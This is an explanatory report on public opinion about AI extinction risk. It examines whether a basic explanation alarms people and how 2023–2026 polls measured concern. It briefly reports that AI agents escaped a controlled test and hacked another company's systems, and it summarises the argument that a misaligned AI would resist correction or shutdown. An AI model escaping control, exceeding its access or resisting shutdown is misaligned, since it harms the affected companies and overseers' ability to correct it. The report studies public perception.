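# Public understanding of AI risk: does a basic explanation lead non-specialists to see AI as dangerous?

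## The claim and what would test it

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently strips them of control over their future. Those who worry about it mostly have in mind superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, which several companies are trying to build. The subject occupied a small circle of researchers for years, but it reached a much wider public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence warning known as the CAIS statement (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept it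 short because, according to the preamble reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might open up discussion.

Some of the people who give such warnings also believe that most people find advanced AI alarming once somebody has explained the basics to them. If so, the public's lack of concern is largely due to a lack of explanation. Otherwise, campaigners could explain the danger to everyone in the country with little effect.

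### The basic explanation

A basic explanation tells non-specialists why advanced AI might be dangerous. It can be as short as a paragraph or as long as an hour. Versions differ, but a newcomer would hear something like the following.

Companies are trying to build AI systems smarter than any person. Engineers train these systems on enormous amounts of data instead of writing them line by line like ordinary software, and even the engineers understand little of what goes on inside them. So nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what its makers want. In a chatbot, this leads to mistakes that the company can correct later. But if a system that could out-plan people had the wrong aims, it would have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it or switching it off, even if it were not conscious and did not hate anyone, and it might be capable enough to succeed.

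The Center for AI Safety's advice page *How to discuss AI Risks* explains this in two sentences, saying that many experts expect AIs far smarter than humans soon and that there is a good chance we will be unable to control them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A listener who accepts that we might lose control has not accepted the book's much stronger claim that we will unless we stop.

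Some informed people reject the explanation's first premise. The computer scientist Cal Newport, for instance, denies in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence. That dispute is separate from the question of how the public reacts, because whether an explanation alarms people does not show whether it is correct.

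### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

Soares and Yudkowsky give the fullest defence of blunt talk. Some of their allies would rather lead with job loss, AI-assisted bioterrorism or the water that data centres use. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, which Soares wrote on behalf of both men for the book's website, gives four reasons not to. First, listeners notice when a speaker presses an issue that he privately thinks secondary, and they trust him less. Second, the substitution is probably unnecessary, since in the pair's experience frank conversation about superintelligence "gets far better reception" than talk of deepfakes. Third, remedies for deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop superintelligence. Fourth, there may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

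Only the points about trust and reception depend on how people react. "Far better reception" also compares one message with another. Warnings about extinction could be received better than warnings about deepfakes and still alarm very few people, so evidence for this comparison is not by itself evidence that the basic explanation alarms most people.

A companion page, *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, comes closer to that stronger claim. It argues that the "major impediment" to people recognising the threat is getting them to understand it. MIRI had already gone as far in its 2024 communications strategy, predicting that policymakers would pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they came to understand that misaligned smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone. In its strongest form, the claim is that people who understand the basic explanation become alarmed,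 and that most people who remain calm have not understood it.

Stated like that, the claim becomes impossible to refute if its advocates assume that anyone who stays calm has not really understood the argument. A fair test needs to check understanding separately from agreement, such as by asking people to restate the argument in their own words.

Soares supports the claim mostly with personal experience, and he is fairly open about its limits. His best-known anecdote, which he also tells in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, is about a dinner where people worried about AI cautiously suggested that it might help terrorists or weapons programmes. An elected official replied that he was much more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years. But the official was already alarmed when he arrived, so his fear did not come from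 anything explained to him that evening.

Soares's other main evidence is the praise the book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But famous people they cold-emailed rarely answered, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The praise shows that serious people outside the field can take the argument seriously, but not what share of the public would.

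Soares also reports that he urged the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies, to speak openly about extinction. They did not, the legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that an even milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation because nobody had told them what was at stake. He concedes that the episode is consistent with both views, so it can't be used to choose between them.

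García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the British campaign group ControlAI's meetings with more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three went on to publicly support a campaign that acknowledges the concern about extinction, which is a much firmer sign of agreement than applause. But these politicians had agreed to a briefing, and García Martínez begins with the CAIS statement and its list of signatories because she finds that "AI poses an extinction risk" invites disbelief when it comes from a stranger. Some of her success may therefore be due to the signatories rather than the explanation.

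People who want the public to worry about AI disagree about how to persuade them. The Center for AI Safety advises starting from shared values and avoiding hyperbole. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations and two partner organisations, argues that talk of extinction will not mobilise people but that talk of jobs and children may. Others care more about keeping the issue out of party politics than about which harm to raise first.

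### Six steps that can come apart

"Finding AI alarming" can mean several things. Someone who hears the basic explanation might:

1. follow the argument;
2. think the danger possible;
3. give it a high probability;
4. worry about it;
5. rank it above other problems;
6. support action against it.

Someone can reach a later one of these steps without having reached the earlier ones. One parliamentarian heard García Martínez's team out and answered that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. He could follow the argument and still think the danger unlikely, because he held a belief about company boards that the explanation had not addressed.

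People can also judge a danger likely without feeling worried about it. The campaign group PauseAI suggests that people may consider the end of humanity rationally but "not feel it". People can also believe that AI poses a risk of extinction and still view it favorably overall. Noah Wilson, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a finding by the research group Rethink Priorities that American adults see a non-negligible risk of extinction from AI within 50 years but still generally expect AI to do more good than harm.

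People also disagree about how AI risk ranks against other problems. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities found that the most common theme among those who disagreed was that other problems mattered more. Even agreeing with the statement doesn't mean ranking AI above other risks, because its wording puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks extinction is only 2% likely could sincerely sign it.

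Private concern may not lead to public support for action. Soares wrote that, as of mid-2025, no member of Congress who had privately praised the book was willing to endorse it publicly. People can also support action without believing that doom is likely. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who gave the book a qualified endorsement, doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction but thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration.

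A researcher who measures "concern" with a single question will miss these distinctions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, separated some of the steps by asking the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares for a probability, their confidence in it, and their view of the CAIS statement. For the probability question, they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so a respondent could give a high probability and still expect somebody to step in.

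### Already alarmed, or alarmed by the explanation?

The claim also leaves unclear whether people see AI as dangerous before they hear an explanation or only afterwards. Both views appear in a mid-2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*. One participant reports that for almost all the "normal people" he talks to, the rule against inventing a godlike AI is "almost a truism", thanks to films such as *The Matrix*. If he is right, people are already alarmed, and campaigners need only tell them that such an AI is being built. Another participant finds ordinary people "mostly open to simple, robust arguments" that sufficiently capable AI could be very dangerous, which implies that the arguments help to persuade them. Max Winga of ControlAI puts even more emphasis on people's lack of knowledge. "Most people aren't aware of what the endgame is,"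 he told CryptoSlate, in *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’*.

If people are already alarmed about AI, concern should be high among those who have never heard the explanation, and hearing it should change little because their concern can't rise much further. If the explanation is what alarms them, concern should start low and rise afterwards. A small effect in an experiment therefore counts against the view that the explanation alarms people, but it may be what the other view predicts. Interpreting it requires knowing how concerned people were before they heard the explanation.

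People might also fall in between, agreeing that AI is dangerous when asked but hardly thinking about it otherwise. This may turn out to be the most common case. Researchers use the word salience for how readily people raise an issue themselves and how high they rank it against others. A prompted question cannot measure salience because it names the danger before asking for a reaction.

### What each kind of evidence can show

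A poll measures how many people give a particular answer to a particular question at a given time. This is direct evidence about whether the public is already alarmed, but it doesn't show what effect an explanation would have. A long poll question can also serve as a short explanation.

A before-and-after study, in which people answer the same questions before and after reading an explanation, can't show whether the explanation caused any change in their answers. Answering the questions once can make people think more about the subject, and frightening news may break between the two rounds. To account for this, researchers can add a comparison group that answers the same questions both times but reads a different text or none. The effect of the explanation is then the change among those who received it minus the change in the comparison group.

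Suppose researchers randomly assign 500 people to read a basic explanation of AI danger and another 500 to read an article of the same length about the history of bicycles. Before and after reading, everyone states whether they worry about AI causing human extinction.

| Text | Worried before | Worried after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic explanation | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Bicycles | 31% | 36% | +5 points |

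The effect is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. Without the bicycle readers, the researchers would have reported 15 points, overstating the effect by half. Ten points would be a real effect, but 55% of those who read the explanation would still not be worried, so "the explanation alarms people" and "the explanation alarms most people" need separate support.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance differences. Researchers could even skip the first round of questions and simply compare the groups afterwards, which here would give 45 − 36 = 9 points. Chance can distort this figure more when fewer people take part. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. With 50 in each, it would be about 19 points, and researchers could hardly tell a strong effect from none.

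The comparison text determines which claim the experiment tests. If the comparison group reads about bicycles, the experiment tests whether the explanation has any effect. To test Soares and Yudkowsky's point about milder substitutes, that group would have to read about deepfakes or job loss. Subtracting one group's results from the other's also doesn't remove every distortion. A demand effect is a change in answers that comes from guessing what the researcher wants. Someone who has just read 500 words on why AI might kill everyone can guess fairly easily, while someone who has read about bicycles has much less to go on. The demand effect therefore occurs mainly in one group, and subtraction leaves most of it in the result.

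Anonymity helps somewhat, though Kestin and Soares acknowledge that it cannot eliminate the social pressure on an audience that has just heard a talk. Researchers can also disguise a study's purpose or check weeks later whether the change has lasted. García Martínez had the same problem with politicians who were too polite to call a briefing a waste of time, so she disregarded compliments and counted introductions made and campaigns supported.

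Self-selection distorts a study's results when people take part because of its subject. People who attend an evening talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably differ from their neighbours. They may already be more worried, which leaves less room for their views to change, or they may be easier to persuade, which would make the change larger. A comparison group drawn from the same audience would give a sound estimate of the talk's effect on that audience, but the result might not apply to anyone else. Testing a claim about "most people" requires participants who are roughly a cross-section of the public.

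People's stated reasons can show where they stop agreeing with the argument, which percentages alone don't show. Someone who says the machines could simply be unplugged has a different objection from someone who accepts the danger but cares more about climate change, and a better explanation might persuade only the first. Stated reasons are weaker evidence of what caused an opinion, since people often explain their opinions after the fact.

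The strong claim would be supported if, in a broad sample, most people who had heard the basic explanation were worried, were clearly more worried than a comparison group, and were still worried some weeks later. High worry in both groups would favour the view that the public was already alarmed. The strongest evidence against both views would be a large number of people who can restate the argument accurately and remain unworried.

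## What people say when pollsters ask about AI danger

Most Americans express worry when pollsters ask whether AI could end humanity, and about a third express strong worry. Pollsters usually ask this without first explaining the danger.

The newest polls followed a run of bad news. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, as Landymore recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

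Public First, a London research firm, began polling Americans for Politico that same weekend. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. Yet in an October survey by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

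Other pollsters asked about related worries. Reuters and Ipsos ran two surveys, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The table follows the pollsters' wording as closely as their published accounts allow. Quinnipiac's dates and sample size come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. Al-Ahed is a partisan outlet, but the percentages it reports match Quinnipiac's own release.

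| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Blaze Media |
| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry | CBS News |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 1,277 adults, ±3 points | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive | The Straits Times |
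| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October | 3,526 registered voters, among 4,506 adults | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% say it could | CNA |
| AP-NORC, autumn | US adults | Speed of AI's development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" | Los Angeles Times |
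| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | US adults | Risks from the growth of AI | High risk of hacking 73%, of many lost jobs 65%, of human extinction 33% | ABC News |

### Why 73%, 63% and 33% can all be true

People can easily be concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", because the phrase covers any possible future threat, even one that humanity would survive. "Concerned" is also ambiguous. One person may be concerned because she thinks extinction is fairly likely, and another because he thinks it is very unlikely but so terrible that even a small chance bothers him. Quinnipiac's 73% includes both, along with everyone who was only "somewhat" concerned.

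Public First instead asked how large the risk is, so the 63% doesn't include people merely because they find extinction terrible. But "moderate" might mean a 2% chance to one respondent and a 40% chance to another. ABC's 33% counts only people who called the risk high.

Polls can count the same view differently depending on what they ask. A woman who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 5% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, tell Public First that the risk is moderate, and tell ABC's pollsters that it isn't high. She would be part of the 73% and the 63% but not the 33%.

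The three polls agree much more closely on how many people gave the strongest answers. Quinnipiac found 38% who were very concerned, Public First found 37% who thought the risk significant or the outcome almost certain, and ABC found 33% who called the risk high. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the polls differ in wording, sample and date. Still, "about a third" describes the strongly alarmed part of the public better than the headline majorities do. Landymore's headline calls the majority "terrified", but Public First asked about risk, not fear. The Express Tribune's headline for the same poll, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is more accurate.

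Answers about AI danger differ between polls, perhaps partly because the polls reach different people, but they also differ between questions in a single poll. In August 2025 Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults for Reuters from its randomly recruited panel. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Government Technology reports that 58% feared AI could risk the future of humankind, while 20% disagreed. Only 47% thought AI was bad for humanity, so at least 11% of respondents must have feared for humankind's future without calling AI bad for humanity.

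People seem more reluctant to call extinction likely than to say that it worries them. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June 2026 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Comparing this figure with ABC's 33% doesn't show that alarm grew over the summer, because "likely" and "high risk" don't mean the same thing and registered voters are not the whole adult population.

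### Which danger people mean

Someone can fear for human survival without fearing what the basic explanation describes, which is an AI that its own makers can't control. When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Many of those who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about survival may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments.

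Quinnipiac made people choose between misuse of AI and AI acting by itself, so the share of Americans who fear AI acting by itself may be higher than the third who chose it. When CBS and YouGov asked about the two dangers separately, most people worried about each, and misuse again worried more people. In AP-NORC's survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

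People can fear extinction from AI even if they doubt that superintelligence is possible. Android Central (2025) reported that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". It also reported that most Americans in the poll thought AI would destroy humanity one day. If both figures are right, more than a tenth of respondents must have given both answers. They may have imagined a computer starting a nuclear war, or a scene from a film, but they were probably not following the argument about superintelligence, which begins with AI that outperforms people.

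Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his greatest worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said that people relate to it. He might well express concern if a pollster asked him about extinction, but he would name losing his job if asked what worried him most.

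The national figures suggest that many people share his priorities. ABC's respondents were more than twice as likely to see a high risk of hacking as a high risk of extinction, and 62% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That answer describes people growing dependent on a tool, whereas the loss of control in the basic explanation involves a machine that resists them. In the October Reuters/Ipsos survey, 84% of voters considered AI a threat to American workers, more than said the same of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%).

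People are also more pessimistic about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. ABC found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 49% thought it was bad for them personally. The difference is fairly small, but it fits an earlier YouGov survey, described by MarketingProfs, in which people expected AI to harm society and the economy more than their own lives. Some people may sincerely report concern about humanity without feeling threatened themselves.

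### What people want done about it

More Americans support precautions than fear for human survival. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 25% weren't concerned about human survival. So at least 11% of adults wanted the standards without being concerned about survival. They could have had hacking, jobs or children in mind, which makes support for regulation poor evidence that people fear extinction.

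The options that pollsters offer also affect how drastic the public's views appear. In Public First's survey, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, including a middle course, 47% preferred to slow down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

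Most respondents to CBS's poll thought that the United States must develop AI, and do so faster than China. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose in September, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. Many Americans apparently want both and put safety first only when they have to choose.

### Whether the events of 2026 changed opinion

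In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. In May, 61% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could threaten civilisation (The Star, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). Both surveys came before the CAIS statement, so the statement cannot have caused this concern.

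The statement did not produce a lasting rise in concern either. When YouGov (2023) put the same question to 1,989 adults in November of that year, 43% were concerned, compared with 46% in April. MarketingProfs reported that the figure had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. Concern might have fallen further without the statement, but any effect it had was too small or too brief to show up in these numbers.

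Concern was growing again well before the summer of 2026. The share of people worried about the end of the human race rose in 2025, according to YouGov. General opinion of AI also worsened. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

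Measuring whether the summer's events added to this requires asking the same question before and after them, but Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI capture only a single moment. The available comparisons show little change.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. But the September survey had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August survey was about the same size, the margin on the difference is nearly 4 points, so opinion may not have changed. OpenAI's hacking incident had also been in the news before the August survey, so the comparison is better suited to detecting the effect of September's warnings than the effect of the incident.

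Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good also showed no real change over the whole summer. The worried share was 55% in March and 53% in September.

The Reuters/Ipsos question on whether AI might risk the future of humankind comes closest to AI extinction risk. CNA reports that roughly the same share of voters held this fear in August 2025 and October 2026. The figures for the two surveys, 58% and 62%, are not directly comparable because the first covers all adults and the second covers registered voters. Opinion did change on letting the government use AI to choose the target of a military strike, which 57% of voters opposed in October, compared with 49% in August 2025. The surveys could therefore detect a change of that size, and they found none in the fear about humankind's future.

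YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey of 18–21 September, suggests a larger shift in opinion. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that worry about human extinction has also risen since 2023, though almost entirely among liberals. That increase had begun by 2025, so the events of summer 2026 can explain at most part of it. The incidents and warnings may have raised concern somewhat, but the national figures do not show Americans suddenly becoming aware of a danger they had never heard of.

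One possible reason is that the negative view was already common. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 39% of 1,320 adults surveyed between June and July 2026 expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, and 18% expected a positive effect. Distrust of the people giving the warnings may also matter. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet Landymore reports that only 26% of Public First's respondents dismissed the leaders' warnings as marketing.

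### Why a rise would not show that explanations work

Even a large rise in September could not have shown the effect of a basic explanation, because everybody lived through the same events and there was no comparison group. In those weeks, Americans also heard about noisy data centres, rising electricity bills and threatened jobs. They were in the middle of an election campaign, and they were hearing from a president who had called warnings about AI a hoax. Any of these might have shifted their answers.

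Hearing about an incident is also different from hearing an explanation. People learn that an AI system got out of a test, but not why a far more capable one might be impossible to stop. In the September Reuters/Ipsos survey, 69% of people said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, but they could have followed it closely without hearing the argument for one.

For the same reason, steady poll numbers don't show that explanations fail. Perhaps very few people heard one. It's also possible that some people became alarmed while a similar number calmed down. Pollsters usually question a new sample each time, so they can't track individuals, and the national total wouldn't show either change.

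Comparing informed people with uninformed ones does not show whether learning about AI alarms people. In YouGov's survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, 36% of all respondents were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI. Learning about AI may have alarmed them, but it may also be that alarmed people read more about AI, or that the people most confident in their own knowledge hold stronger opinions generally.

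The pattern is reversed among actual specialists. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short descriptions of what AI might do or become, such as "AI considers humans as a threat", for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts generally saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value. AI experts have not necessarily heard the case for extinction risk, and most of the scenarios were about matters such as health care, work or art. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people fear AI more as they learn more about it.

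### Other countries

Americans are among the more pessimistic people in the world about AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), which draws on a survey of 32 countries, found that Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. People in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain are more nervous and less excited about AI than people in most other countries. American or British evidence alone is therefore not enough to support a claim about what "most people" think.

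The share of Australians who think the potential risks of AI outweigh its potential benefits to society rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). The question covered every kind of risk, from lost jobs to lost privacy, so the majority may not have had extinction in mind. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry in Britain, based on a poll taken after September's warnings.

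A Russian survey of 3–6 November 2026 comes closer to the basic explanation. The research company Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% considered them definitely justified, 41% rather justified and 31% exaggerated. The newspaper puts the worried share at over 60%, but its figures add up to 59%. That is close to the 62% of American voters who thought AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future, though the Russian question did not mention humankind's future. The Russian question also let people answer that the fears were exaggerated, which makes its majority more convincing than one from a question that mentions only the concern.

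In Russia, older people were more likely to consider the fear of losing control justified: 68% of those over 60 did, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the United States, young people are more negative about AI. ABC found that 65% of adults under 30 thought it was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 about how fast it is developing.

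## Whether people raise AI danger unprompted

A person can tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival without caring less about inflation, changing her vote or thinking about AI again, and she can express just as much concern about every other danger the pollster mentions. People readily express concern in surveys. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that registered voters rated 16 issues before the American midterm elections and, on average, called about half of them "very important" to their vote.

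AI is less likely to score high when people must answer in their own words or choose between problems. People who bring up AI themselves must already have had it in mind, and ranking it first means putting it above every other problem. The polling company Gallup has asked Americans to name the country's most important problem for about 90 years, and according to Newsbomb's *Gallup*, the question is valuable because people can answer in their own words.

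Prompted questions tend to overstate how alarmed people are about AI, while open questions and rankings tend to understate it because they miss people who worry about AI but worry more about something else.

### What Britons expect to end humanity

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities gave British adults three blank spaces to list the things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 1,452 remained after quality checks. A language model sorted their answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. They then weighted the results to match the British adult population by age, gender, ethnicity, region, education and vote at the 2024 general election.

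They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. The table compares their estimates with a 2023 YouGov poll, in which people could choose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Named in people's own words | Chosen from YouGov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
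| AI | 9% | 17% |

The 42% also includes other weapons of mass destruction but leaves out people who simply wrote "war". Counting them brings the total to 75%.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on such dangers, had earlier asked Americans and Dutch people a similar open question. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI, so the British figure is unlikely to be due to chance.

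These figures don't show how many people would bring up AI in ordinary conversation, since the researchers had already told respondents to think about extinction. Respondents also didn't have to fear AI to name it, because even someone sure that humanity will survive the century could fill in the three blanks.

On the other hand, three blanks may be too few. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction from AI would leave it out if they thought climate change, nuclear war and pandemics were all more likely causes. The limit of three may explain why voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. Rethink Priorities suggests that they may have had a blank to fill because they were much less likely to name climate change.

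### AI against other public problems

In 2018, before chatbots made AI widely known, Americans ranked it low among global risks. Researchers asked 2,000 of them to rate a selection of 15 risks, and *Appendix C* to the report gives the average scores. Respondents put the likelihood of "harmful consequences of AI" at 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the 15. Natural disasters scored highest, at 69%, followed by cyber attacks at 68%. AI also had the second-lowest score for impact, just above a failure to address climate change.

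Respondents thought harm from AI was almost as likely as not, but they rated every other risk in the survey at least as likely. A poll that asked only about AI would have made the public look fairly worried. "Harmful consequences" also covers far more than extinction, so the survey is better evidence of how AI ranks among risks than of how much people fear the worst outcome.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that the use of AI still ranked below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and several other problems in importance. Respondents weren't especially enthusiastic about AI either, as only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity.

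Online searches are another sign of what is on people's minds. According to the same paper, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the CAIS statement and other well-publicised warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories seem to have prompted more searches about regulation than the warnings did, though a rise in searches doesn't show why each person searched.

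### The 2026 midterm elections

By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI companies had disclosed serious incidents and their own leaders had called for a slowdown. Several pollsters measured how much AI mattered to Americans in the months before the vote. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults its open question by telephone in July. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reports what voters said that same month when asked what they most wanted candidates to talk about. Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026) gives ratings of 16 issues from a later survey that included 3,917 registered voters. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* describes a pre-election poll by AP-NORC.

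| Poll, 2026 | Question | Most common answer | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July | Most important problem facing the country, in people's own words | Government and poor leadership, 28% | "Advancement of computers/technology", under 1% |
| Pew Research Center, July | What candidates for Congress should talk about, in people's own words | The economy, 29% | Not among the published answers, the smallest of which is 4% |
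| AP-NORC, October (National Herald) | What should be a high priority for Congress | Lowering living costs, about 80% | New laws on AI, about 40% |
| Pew Research Center, 28 September–4 October | Whether each issue is very important to one's vote | The economy, 84% | 44%, 11th of 16 issues |

When pollsters include AI in a list of issues, respondents now give it middling importance. In Pew's autumn survey it came within three points of abortion, gun policy, the size of government, and environment and climate policy, so its exact rank among them means little. About as many voters wanted Congress to prioritise AI laws as wanted it to prioritise investigating the Trump administration.

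AI ranked higher still in a September Emerson College poll. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports that AI regulation came immediately after immigration and gasoline prices among the issues voters considered important. But a rank without percentages doesn't show how many voters cared about AI regulation, and the rank also depends on which other issues Emerson included.

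Americans rarely mention AI when asked to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists no separate category for it. The closest category, advances in computers and technology, stood at 1% in August and September, which is about a dozen people in a sample the size of July's. It had been below 1% in most months earlier in the year, but a change of a few respondents is too small to count as a rise.

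Gallup's categories may hide some concern about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that people see AI as one of several forces that make life less secure, rather than as a separate problem. Someone who expects AI to take their job might therefore answer "unemployment". But only 1% of Gallup's respondents in July named unemployment or jobs, so the share raising AI would still be tiny even if all of them had AI in mind.

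AI therefore still ranks low, as it did in 2025, when people answer open questions, but this is only partly true when they choose from a list. Nobody can say how far AI has risen, because Seismic asked people in five countries about public problems, while Pew asked American voters about an election. A higher rank also would not show that more people fear extinction. UA.News attributes AI becoming a campaign issue to concerns about jobs, security, regulation and data centres. On election day, voters asked to pick the single most important issue from a list put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

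### Disbelief or helplessness

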